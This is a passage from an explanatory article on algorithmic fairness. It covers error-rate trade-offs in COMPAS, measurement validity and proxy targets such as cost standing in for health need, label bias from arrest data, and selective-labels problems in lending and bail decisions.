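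COMPAS, too, would have had to flag fewer of the defendants who were arrested again. If the share of its flags that were correct had stayed the same in each group, it could have brought both gaps in error rates within five percentage points only by flagging at most about 42 percent of the Black defendants and 47 percent of the white defendants who were arrested again. It actually flagged 72 and 52 percent. Allowing small gaps therefore means giving up exact equality and, when prediction is as hard as it was in Broward County, many correct flags as well. Bell and colleagues add that dividing people into smaller groups, for example by race and sex together, usually widens the differences in base rates and leaves fewer solutions.

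### Changing what people do

All of these methods take the base rates as given. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, published in April 2026, the political scientists Elizabeth Maggie Penn and John Patty let an institution change them. In their model, people decide whether to comply with a rule, such as a tax law, knowing that an algorithm will then judge them from imperfect evidence. Complying has a cost, which varies from person to person and can be negative for people who would rather comply anyway. A favourable decision brings a reward, which Penn and Patty call the *stakes*. A person complies if

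cost ≤ stakes × (T − F)

where T is the chance of a favourable decision for someone who complies and F is the chance for someone who does not. If the algorithm cannot tell the two apart, T equals F and the reward gives nobody a reason to comply.

The institution first randomizes some decisions until T and F are the same in both groups, which equalizes the error rates. It then adjusts the stakes for each group until the same share of each complies. The base rates are now equal, so a favourable decision also means the same thing in both groups. Penn and Patty prove that this is always possible in their model and never requires discouraging anyone from complying.

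Equal compliance usually requires the same decision to have different consequences for different groups. In their first example, the average burden of complying is 0 in one group and 1 in the other, with the same spread around the average. Without any added incentive, 50 percent of the first group and 16 percent of the second would comply. If T is 60 percent and F is 40 percent, equal compliance requires a favourable decision to be worth five units more to members of the second group than to members of the first. Whenever complying is harder across the board for one group, equal stakes cannot produce equal compliance.

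Equal stakes can produce equal compliance if the cost distributions cross. Suppose the average costs are still 0 and 1, but costs in the first group are twice as spread out. Offering everyone the same, large enough reward then brings compliance to 84 percent in both groups. But if the second group's average cost is −1 instead of 1, equal stakes produce equal compliance only if the institution punishes people for complying. Compliance then falls from 50 percent in the first group and 84 percent in the second to 16 percent in both. The error rates are equal and favourable decisions mean the same thing in both groups, but far fewer people obey the law.

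Penn and Patty do not recommend a particular scheme. They point out that governments already set different stakes for different people, as with fines that rise with income, although stakes that depended on race would be far more controversial. Their model also assumes that people can still choose how to behave when they learn how the algorithm will judge them. This is true of someone about to file a tax return, but not of a patient awaiting a diagnosis or a defendant whose criminal record is already complete.

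## What goes wrong when the thing predicted cannot be observed?

The fairness measures and theorems so far all compare a prediction with a recorded outcome. Often that outcome is only a proxy for what an institution wants to know. A model then learns to predict the proxy, and more records only make it better at doing so. Changing the target variable can help a great deal, as it did for a tool that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care.

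In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) use ideas from the social sciences to explain the problem. Computer systems often deal in constructs, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a person's socioeconomic status, which developers have to infer from things they can observe. They do this through a *measurement model*, which always rests on assumptions, for instance that students' test scores fully reflect a teacher's effectiveness. If an assumption is false, what the system measures may not match the construct. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms that fairness researchers discuss are direct results of such mismatches.

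They add that computer scientists tend to overlook these mismatches, because they treat the recorded outcome as the truth and check only how well a model predicts it in new cases. A model can pass that check and still predict the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach support their claim with well-known cases rather than a count, so it is unclear how much unfairness the mismatches explain. Some gaps have other causes. For example, face analysis programs became much better at classifying darker-skinned women without any change in what their developers wanted to predict.

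An agency that uses recorded income to measure socioeconomic status makes two assumptions, even though its measurement model is very simple. It assumes that status depends only on income, which is false for an artist with a low income and a large fortune. It also assumes that its records show people's true income.

The second assumption failed in Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. According to Human Rights Watch, the benefit's computer system added up the wages a claimant received over a one-month period that began when the person made the claim. If someone received £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29, both payments could fall in the same period. The system would then treat £2,000 as the person's monthly wage and reduce the benefit. Each recorded payment was correct, but the total was not the person's monthly income. Many people, especially those with irregular paydays,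 received much less than they were entitled to.

### Errors that depend on the group

Jacobs and Wallach write the simplest model of error as

measurement = true value + error

If someone measures a person's height many times with a good ruler, some measurements will be too high and others too low. The errors cancel out as the measurements accumulate, so the average approaches the true height.

Heights on dating websites are different. Researchers found that both men and women overstate their height there, but that men do so more often and by more. Part of the error now depends on the group:

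measurement = true value + average error in the group + random error

More profiles average out only the random error. For the averages of two groups, this leaves

recorded difference = true difference + difference in average error

If men add two centimetres to their heights on average and women add one, the recorded height difference between the sexes is one centimetre too large, and collecting more profiles would not correct it. A model trained on these profiles would learn to predict the exaggerated heights. Testing it on other profiles from the same website would not reveal the problem, because those heights are exaggerated too.

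If measurement error added the same amount to everyone's value, the model could still rank people correctly, which is enough for some decisions. Errors that differ between groups also distort the ranking. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls measurement bias inevitable but especially problematic when it biases the target variable against a vulnerable group.

### A teacher who scored 6 and then 96

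Many American school districts rate teachers with *value-added models*, which use changes in students' test scores to estimate how much each teacher contributed to those changes. One widely used system, EVAAS, assumes that a teacher is average until the evidence suggests otherwise. It treats a student's score as the district average plus the effects of the student's current and past teachers, each weighted by that teacher's share of the teaching.

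Tim Clifford, a respected New York City middle school teacher with more than 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 on a value-added model one year and 96 the next. A teacher's effectiveness is very unlikely to change that much in a year, so the model probably lacked *test-retest reliability*, the degree to which repeated measurements agree when the thing being measured has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach take this case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*.

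If the swing came from chance differences between Clifford's classes, more data would help, because averaging his scores over several years would make them steadier. But averaging cannot remove an error that points the same way every year. According to Amrein-Beardsley and Geiger, EVAAS regularly rated teachers lower if their schools had more non-white students, poorer students, English language learners or students in special education. More effective teachers may avoid those schools, but Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that the scores reflect social inequality. If they are right, more years of data would make these teachers' scores steadier but leave them too low.

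*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Holstein and colleagues, 2022) notes that a highly unreliable measurement cannot be valid, although a reliable one may still be invalid. Reliability is therefore worth checking early, and the check can be easy. The builders of Universal Credit's system could have calculated the same person's income using periods that began on different days. The totals would have differed, revealing the mistake before anyone lost money.

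### Seven aspects of validity

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. Each suggests a question about a teacher's score:

| Aspect | Question |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible to people who know the teachers? |
| Content validity | Do students' test scores capture everything that makes a teacher effective, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with other sound measures of effectiveness? |
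| Discriminant validity | Do the scores also pick up something else, such as the wealth of the students' families? |
| Predictive validity | Do students of highly rated teachers do better in ways that the model did not use, such as finishing school? |
| Hypothesis validity | If researchers expect teachers to improve with experience, do the scores rise with experience? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to teaching when schools use the scores to decide whom to fire? |

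Jacobs and Wallach describe the construct validity of a measurement as a matter of degree. People have to support it with reasons, and no single answer settles it. Face validity, which is whether the scores look plausible, is the weakest evidence. Implausible scores can warn of a problem, but finding that scores look plausible does little to show that the measurement is valid.

Developers must define the construct before they can judge content validity, which depends on whether the measurement includes the right things and combines them in the right way. EVAAS may do neither, because test scores show only part of what a teacher achieves and the effects of successive teachers may not simply add together.

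Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, received a low value-added score despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her students' parents. This is a problem with convergent validity, the extent to which different measures of the same thing agree. Agreement can also mislead, because two risk tools that both use arrests as a proxy for crime will probably agree even if arrests are a poor measure of crime.

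A measurement can have discriminant validity and still be correlated with other things. In the United States, socioeconomic status is closely related to race and somewhat related to gender, so Jacobs and Wallach would distrust a measure of it that had no correlation with race or a perfect correlation with gender.

Predictive validity differs from accuracy on new cases because it concerns outcomes the model was not trained to predict. Coston and colleagues give an example from child welfare. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores the risk that authorities will remove a child from home. Its researchers found that children with higher scores were also at higher risk of going to hospital with an injury. This suggests that the score reflects danger to the child and not just the agency's habits.

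Hypothesis validity is similar, and some researchers treat the two as one. For example, a measure of socioeconomic status should show that people with lower status tend to have worse health. A measure that used only income would mostly show this, but wealthy college students would stand out as healthy people with low incomes. Such exceptions can reveal what a measure leaves out, in this case wealth.

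Consequential validity is the hardest aspect to interpret, since an accurate measurement can have bad consequences. But consequences can also affect the measurement. When school districts began using value-added scores to make decisions about jobs and resources, some schools manipulated the scores and teachers had a reason to teach to the test, so a rising score became weaker evidence of better teaching.

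Coston and colleagues suggest that, before building a model, developers imagine an oracle who can answer any question about the future, write down what they would ask, and check whether the outcomes they have on record match that question. A child welfare agency might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. Its records may show only whether someone reports the family to the hotline again. People can report a family when the child has suffered no harm, and they are more likely to report poor families and families of colour than other families at the same level of risk.

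### Cost as a stand-in for need

Health systems run care management programmes that offer patients with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients. The industry estimates that it applies such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Outsiders can rarely see how these tools work, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to the inputs, scores and target variable of a widely used one for their paper *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

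The programmes are meant for the patients who would benefit most, and health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest need for care. The tool uses future cost as a proxy for need. It uses a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enroll them.

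The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

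Obermeyer and colleagues simulated how selection would change without the disparity. They repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient just above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This increase shows the size of the disparity but not how well a new tool would perform, because the simulation used patients' race and their actual health in the year that the tool was trying to predict.

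The hospital's doctors corrected little of the disparity, although they saw additional information about the patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have made that figure 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9 percent.

### Why more cost records would not have helped

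The tool had learned to predict cost, and its scores were roughly calibrated for cost among both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An audit that compared the scores only with cost would have found little wrong.

The problem was that Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible reasons. Poverty can make it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, even for people with insurance. Black patients may also trust the health system less, and doctors may treat them differently. The overall averages don't show this gap in spending because Black patients were sicker, and so cost more on average than white patients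 ($8,442 compared with $7,540).

In the error model, need is the true value, cost is the measurement, and the shortfall in spending is an error that depends on race. More cost records would make estimates of that shortfall more precise but would not remove it, even if they came from Black patients, because those records would show the same lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health."

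More features could even make the disparity worse. Suppose the developers added each patient's distance from the nearest clinic. If people who live far away need just as much care but get less of it, the model would predict their costs more accurately by giving them lower scores.

One of the researchers' experiments also suggests that better cost data would not have solved the problem. They trained a new cost model on this hospital's patients, whereas the commercial tool had been trained on national data. The new model's highest-risk group was 14.1 percent Black, compared with 17.7 percent for the commercial tool. The figures come from somewhat different sets of patients, but they are no evidence that local cost records reduced the disparity.

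### What changed with a better target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained two more models in the same way, again without using race, but with different target variables. One predicted *avoidable costs*, meaning the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The other predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each model ranked highest:

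| Target variable | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of avoidable costs | Group's share of chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the prediction target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The new group accounted for less of the total cost but more of the illness. The change is therefore an improvement if the programme is meant to find sick patients, but not if its main purpose is to find expensive ones.

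The tool's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same data, features and training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 percent. The test used existing records, and they still planned to develop a better version for actual use. But the result is strong evidence that a measurement fix can remove most of a large disparity without a new statistical method.

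A later paper, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), helps explain why the fix worked. The team used artificial patient records that the original researchers had generated from the real ones and released publicly. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and checked the errors in this prediction separately for five groups of similar patients.

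The converted score was about right on average but wrong for particular kinds of patients. It underestimated illness by 0.78 conditions among patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions, and overestimated it among healthier patients. About 49 percent of Black patients' records fell into the underestimated group, compared with 33 percent of white patients' records. Part of the disparity therefore arose because the score understated severe illness in both Black and white patients, and Black patients were more often severely ill. A gap between Black and white patients also remained within the underestimated group. Modenesi and colleagues then trained two models, one on cost and one on chronic conditions. The cost model made errors for the same kinds of patients as the commercial score. For the model trained on chronic conditions, the data ruled out an average error of more than 0.25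 conditions in any of the five groups.

The fix was possible because the hospital already had records of illness. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) treats cost and illness as different kinds of property, a mismatch that developers can address by choosing better labels. But the new target, the number of chronic conditions, is itself a measurable stand-in for need. It counts only diagnosed conditions, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that substandard care leads to underdiagnosis. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the new target also understates their need. Laboratory results only partly solve this problem, because patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer of them. Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost also keeps the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the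 programme.

### A statistical test for predicting the wrong thing

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns discriminant validity into a statistical test. An auditor chooses one or more acceptable outcomes that could stand in for the construct, and one "impermissible" quantity that the score should not mainly predict, such as race. The test checks whether the score predicts the acceptable outcomes better than the impermissible quantity.

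The auditor first uses a separate set of cases to convert the score into a probability for each outcome, because a score designed to predict grades is not itself a probability of belonging to a race. The auditor then calculates a *loss* for each person and outcome, which is larger the further the probability was from the truth. If there is only one acceptable outcome, the test compares each person's loss for that outcome with their loss for the impermissible quantity. If there are several, it ranks each person's losses and checks whether the impermissible quantity tends to have a worse rank than it would by chance.

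The test starts by assuming that the score predicts the impermissible quantity at least as well as it predicts an acceptable outcome. A score passes only if the data give strong evidence against this assumption. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the score may be invalid or the sample may be too small.

Coston applied the test to a model that used law school applicants' admission test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the outcome it predicted worst for 46 percent of people and best for only 2 percent. It did not pass for race, which it predicted best for 91 percent.

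The result for race is weaker evidence than it seems, because 93 percent of the people in the data were white. Someone who knew only that figure could give everyone a 93 percent chance of being white, and by Coston's measure the loss would be 0.07 for each white person. For grades split at the median, the best uninformed guess is 50 percent, which gives everyone a loss of 0.69. Even a random score would therefore seem to predict race better than it predicts grades for 93 percent of people. Coston converts the scores partly to keep differences in base rates from affecting the result, but they still affect it.

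A further test, on family income, shows the problem. The model scored a person from the highest income category above someone from outside it in only 54 percent of random pairs, barely better than chance. Yet after the conversion, the model's loss was lower on income than on grades for 92 percent of people. About 92 percent of people were also outside the highest income category.

Comparisons of random pairs do not depend on base rates, and they still raise concern about race. When one person was white and the other was not, the model ranked the white person higher in 89 percent of pairs. When one person had above-median first-year grades and the other had lower grades, it ranked the person with better grades higher in only 63 percent. The exact figures may be unreliable because the data were missing some people, particularly non-white applicants.

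Coston also tested COMPAS, with a new arrest as the acceptable outcome. The results were inconclusive for being under 25 and, by a very narrow margin, for being Black. Since defendants under 25 were a minority, base rates may have affected the result for age. But in random pairs of a younger and an older defendant, COMPAS gave the younger one the higher score 69 percent of the time, and in pairs where only one defendant had a new arrest, it gave that defendant the higher score 70 percent of the time. The score may therefore contain little information about risk beyond a defendant's youth, although young people's higher risk of arrest would also explain some of the similarity between the two figures.

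An auditor who only compared the health-care tool's average scores by race could have missed its flaw, because the averages were nearly the same, at the 50th percentile for white patients and the 52nd for Black patients. Finding the flaw required comparing cost with illness, and an auditor would have had to suspect a mismatch between them before choosing that test.

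## When can better measurement not recover the truth?

Health systems could correct the tool that predicted cost because they also had records of illness. A court that wants to predict crime has only records of arrests and convictions, and many crimes lead to neither. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem label bias and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They note that lenders face less of it, because a missed payment is itself the event a lender wants to predict.

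### Two explanations for the same arrests

Suppose that within two years police rearrest 30 percent of the people in group A and 20 percent of those in group B. If police never arrest anyone who has not reoffended, then in each group

rearrest rate = share who reoffend × share of reoffenders whom police arrest

Call the last term the detection rate. At least two very different worlds fit these figures:

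| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| World 1: share who reoffend | 50% | 50% |
| World 1: detection rate | 60% | 40% |
| World 2: share who reoffend | 60% | 40% |
| World 2: detection rate | 50% | 50% |
| Rearrest rate in either world | 30% | 20% |

In world 1 the difference in arrests comes entirely from policing, and in world 2 entirely from behaviour. Arrests could also understate the difference in behaviour. If 75 percent of A and 40 percent of B reoffended, detection rates of 40 percent for A and 50 percent for B would produce the same arrest data as in worlds 1 and 2.

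Each group gives one equation with two unknowns. A million more arrest records would make the 30 and 20 percent figures more precise, but each equation would still have two unknowns. Recording more features about each person does not help either, because the same equation, with the same two unknowns, applies to each combination of features.

The correct risk scores depend on which world the court is in. Suppose a model gives one person in each group a 24 percent chance of rearrest, and detection rates do not vary within a group. In world 2, both people have a 48 percent chance of reoffending, so it is right to score them alike. In world 1, the chance is 40 percent for the person in A and 60 percent for the person in B. If a court corrected its scores for world 1 but was actually in world 2, it would estimate the average risk at 50 percent in both groups, which is too low for A and too high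 for B.

Doctors face the same difficulty when a disease seems less common in one group, because that group may be healthier or may be underdiagnosed. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* describes label biases as "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data" and suggests carefully planned experiments to study biased diagnosis. A hospital could, for instance, thoroughly examine a random sample of patients, but nobody can examine last year's crimes this way.

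### Evidence from outside the arrest records

Surveys can provide a second measure of offending. They suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug crimes. This pattern looks much more like world 1 than world 2, and it is a good reason not to train a model on drug arrests.

Many criminologists therefore prefer to use data on arrests for violent crime. Police have less discretion over whether to make these arrests, and the racial make-up of the people they arrest roughly matches what victims report. The victims' reports come mainly from the National Crime Victimization Survey, which questions a representative sample of American households. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that the arrests are in line with what people say about their own offending.

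Victim surveys are little use for crimes that have no victim or whose victim did not see the offender. Self-reports come mainly from young people in a few places, such as Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona, and respondents may conceal what they did. A match in overall racial make-up shows only that detection rates are similar on average, and they could still differ widely between places, crimes and kinds of offender.

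Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, checked for such differences. They used crimes that police in 16 American states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016, and kept the roughly 3.5 million violent incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. They then calculated how often an incident led to an arrest:

| | White offenders | Black offenders |
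|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

White offenders were more likely to face arrest, the opposite of the pattern for drugs. Much of the gap came from geography. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 percent in and around Nashville. Within each city, the rates for Black and white offenders were similar. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and 5 percent of those with a white offender, so the state as a whole had a large racial gap. Detroit had a similar effect on Michigan's figures.

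Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into solving less serious crimes against Black victims, and residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data do not record how much victims and witnesses cooperated, so they could not show which explanation matters more. A regression could not isolate the effect of an offender's race either. Its estimate changed with the sample, and for some crimes it changed sign when the victim was Black.

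A risk tool trained on pooled arrests from both Tennessee cities would tend to underestimate the risk posed by the kinds of people more common in Memphis. It could also underestimate that risk for sex offenders, because so few rapes lead to an arrest. The same distortions affect the tool's features, since a defendant's number of previous arrests is an incomplete count of previous crimes.

The FBI data cannot supply a correction. They leave out crimes that nobody reported, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent incidents to the police. Some agencies may also fail to submit incidents that ended without an arrest. A correction for *re*arrest would also require following individuals over time, but the data do not identify offenders. If each offense carries a 30 percent chance of arrest, independently of the others, police will arrest 30 percent of people who offend once but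 83 percent of those who offend five times. Turning arrest rates per crime into detection rates per person therefore requires knowing how often people offend, which nobody observes directly.

### Auditing a tool against arrests

Undetected crime affects fairness audits as well as predictions. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) calculated how much undetected crime would overturn an audit's findings. For simplicity, they assumed that there were no wrongful arrests and that all "hidden recidivists", people who reoffend without being caught, were white. Their analysis therefore covers the case where white reoffenders escape arrest more often than Black ones.

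In ProPublica's original data on COMPAS, the two groups would have the same rate of reoffending if 12 percent of the white defendants, about 295 people, were hidden recidivists. The effect on the audit depends on how many of the 295 COMPAS had flagged. Applying the paper's formulas to ProPublica's counts gives these figures for white defendants:

| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Flagged people who reoffend |
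|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| COMPAS flagged none of the 295 | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| COMPAS flagged them as often as known white recidivists | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| COMPAS flagged all of the 295 | 5% | 37% | 94% |
| *Black defendants, for comparison* | *45%* | *28%* | *63%* |

Here the base rates are equal, yet both gaps in error rates remain no matter which defendants are the hidden recidivists, so the common explanation, unequal base rates, does not account for them. If COMPAS flagged the hidden recidivists about as often as it flagged the white recidivists whom police caught, the gap in false positive rates would be larger than the recorded one. Predictive parity, the basis of Northpointe's defence, would also fail, because a flag would be correct far more often for white defendants.

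A finding of calibration is even easier to overturn. COMPAS passes a standard statistical test of calibration by race, but Fogliato and colleagues found that 20 hidden recidivists, all with a score of 8, would be enough to make it fail. If they were spread over several scores, about 30 would be enough.

Reoffenders who are never arrested can also make an unbiased tool seem biased. A risk score built from Pennsylvania sentencing records overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest compared with that of Black offenders. If 6.9 percent of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, beyond any share that did so in both groups, the score could have been calibrated for reoffending.

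Some of these results depend on hidden recidivists being concentrated where they distort the measurements most, which is unlikely, though the data alone cannot rule it out. The assumption that hidden recidivists are mostly white is reasonable for drug crimes, but the FBI data on robbery and assault suggest the opposite. COMPAS predicts any new misdemeanor or felony, so its target mixes crimes with opposite biases.

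An institution could try to avoid the problem by forcing a model's error rates to be equal. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that this can give a false impression of fairness, because a model can satisfy equalized odds on the recorded labels while violating it on the true ones. In the two-worlds example, suppose that a tool flags 70 percent of the people whom police rearrest and 40 percent of everyone else, in both groups. It satisfies equalized odds for arrests. Suppose also that police catch flagged and unflagged reoffenders equally often, so that the tool flags 70 percent of hidden reoffenders too. Subtracting these from the flagged people without an arrest leaves the flagged people who did not reoffend:

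| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True false positive rate in world 1 | 28% | 22% |
| True false positive rate in world 2 | 17.5% | 30% |

The tool treats innocent members of A worse in one world and innocent members of B worse in the other. An auditor who has only arrest records cannot tell which group the tool treats unfairly.

### When another feature makes predictions worse

When the label is a proxy, adding a feature can make predictions worse, as adding distance from a clinic could for the health-care tool. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show when this happens in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Consider two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Someone living there can build up the same record with fewer crimes, so that person has probably committed fewer. If neighbourhood has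 little effect on behaviour, he is also less likely to offend again. But he is more likely to be caught if he does, and a model trained on arrests will give him a higher risk score for living there.

In general, developers should leave out a feature that enters the model linearly if, among people who are alike on the other features, its correlations with the proxy and with the true outcome have opposite signs. Leaving it out lowers the model's average squared error in predicting the true outcome. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise, more features are still better.

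Developers can calculate a feature's correlation with arrests from their records, but they have to assume its correlation with crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county, but they had to simulate who went on to offend, under a range of assumptions about how neighbourhood relates to crime. For the same reason, the Wisconsin finding that neighbourhood data made models fairer holds for court records but may not hold for crime.

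### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even an outcome that is easy to measure may be missing for many people. A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan, and an employer learns how well someone works only after hiring them. Computer scientists call this the problem of *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that in bail cases, earlier decisions hide the outcomes that risk tools are meant to predict. Nobody can observe whether a defendant held in jail would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released.

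A model trained on accepted applicants learns only about people whom a human chose, and that human may have relied on information missing from the file, such as how an applicant behaved in an interview. Rejected applicants with the same recorded features may then be worse risks than the accepted ones, or better risks if the human was prejudiced.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem as a student consultant to a company that made very small loans. He could check the outcome when a loan officer approved an applicant whom the model would have refused. But when the officer refused an applicant whom the model would have approved, there was no loan and so no outcome to check.

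The larger this blind spot, the less an audit can establish. Suppose a model would approve 700 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, loan officers approved 600 of the 700, and 60 defaulted. The other 100 have no repayment record, so the default rate among all 700 could be anywhere from 9 to 23 percent (60 to 160 defaults). In group B, officers approved only 400 of the 700, and 40 defaulted, so the rate could be anywhere from 6 to 49 percent. The lender knows least about the group it has turned away most often, and more records of the same kind would not narrow the range.

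Unlike undetected crime, these outcomes can sometimes be observed. A bank can lend to a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and see who repays. Courts cannot easily experiment like this, but many assign cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have jailed, which shows how such defendants behave after release. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds on earlier work that used these differences between judges.

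D'Amour explains a related result by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Suppose a court randomly assigns cases to judges with or without advice from an AI system. The two groups of cases will contain about the same number of people who would reoffend if released, so that unknown number cancels out when researchers compare the groups. This lets researchers calculate exactly how much better or worse the judges do with the advice. But they can only put bounds on how well the AI would do alone, because it would release some people whom no judge in the trial released.

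Some defendants are never released, so no one can observe what they would have done if they had been. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Standard corrections for missing data don't work in these cases because they require everyone to have some chance of being observed. Another approach is to assume that if experts consistently reject a certain kind of case, the outcome would have been bad. That may be sensible for murder suspects, but if loan officers consistently reject applicants from a minority out of prejudice, the same assumption treats those rejections as evidence that the applicants would have defaulted.

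### Two assumptions about what the data hide

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, divide a decision into three spaces. The *construct space* contains people as they really are in the respects that matter, such as an applicant's perseverance. The *observed space* contains what an institution can record about them, such as answers to a questionnaire about perseverance. The *decision space* contains the results, such as offers of admission. An algorithm connects only the observed space to the decision space.

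Each space has a measure of distance, so that similar people are close together. Friedler and colleagues define a process as fair if people who are close together in the construct space receive similar decisions. Since nobody can see the construct space, a designer has to assume something about it, and they describe two common assumptions:

- *What you see is what you get*: the distance between any two people is nearly the same in the observed space as in the construct space.
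- *We're all equal*: in the construct space, the groups as wholes are nearly identical, although individuals within them differ.

Under the first assumption, a designer can achieve fairness by treating people with similar records similarly. If records distort distances by at most δ, two people who are truly close can be at most δ further apart in their records, so a rule that preserves distances between records will give them similar decisions. This works only for graded decisions, because a yes-or-no rule can always give opposite decisions to two almost identical people.

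Under the second assumption, any large difference between groups in the records must come from the way institutions observe people, which Friedler and colleagues call *structural bias*. The designer should then give the groups similar decisions overall, as demographic parity requires.

Each method goes wrong when its assumption is false, and both assumptions can be false at once because the truth may lie between them. Suppose two groups' true average abilities are 60 and 50, but a biased test records them as 60 and 40. Treating the scores as accurate doubles the real difference, and treating the groups as equal erases it.

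To choose between them using data, we would have to compare the observed space with the construct space, but we only have access to the observed space. World 1 satisfies "we're all equal", while in world 2 arrests accurately reflect the groups' relative offending, and both produce the same records. Partial checks are possible. For example, Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that some verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admission test, work differently for African-American students. But such studies generally compare students with similar overall scores, so they can identify an unusual question but would miss a bias that affected the whole test.

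"We're all equal" can also mean that the groups do differ, but an institution should disregard the difference because it arises from circumstances outside people's control. This is a moral position, so no measurement could refute it.

Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, doubt that the construct space adds anything but confusion. They argue that if nobody can know it, claims about how records distort it are only assumptions. They add that many institutions want to predict something concrete, like loan default, rather than an abstraction like creditworthiness. This is a fair point about lending but a weaker one about courts, because an undetected assault injures its victim just as much as one that ends in an arrest. Even when nobody can observe a construct directly, several sources may still contain evidence of it, as the surveys of drug use show.

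### Combining several flawed measures

If no single measure is reliable, researchers can try combining several. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues, 2020) treats true health as a *latent variable*, an unobserved variable that influences many observed ones. The paper uses eight proxies for health, including total cost, avoidable cost, the number of chronic conditions and several laboratory results, all taken from the data released with the study of the health-care tool. A statistical model estimates latent health from what the proxies have in common, and then predicts it from the previous year's records.

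After the team corrected a cost-based score for race, Black patients still had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. When the team predicted latent health instead, most of that difference disappeared. This is encouraging, but the method partly guarantees it, since the number of chronic conditions was one of the eight proxies for latent health.

The method can also estimate whether a proxy favours one group. Boeschoten and colleagues let cost depend on race as well as on health, and found that white patients cost 21.9 percent more than equally healthy Black patients. (A note to their table implies the opposite direction, but the text agrees with what the original study found.)

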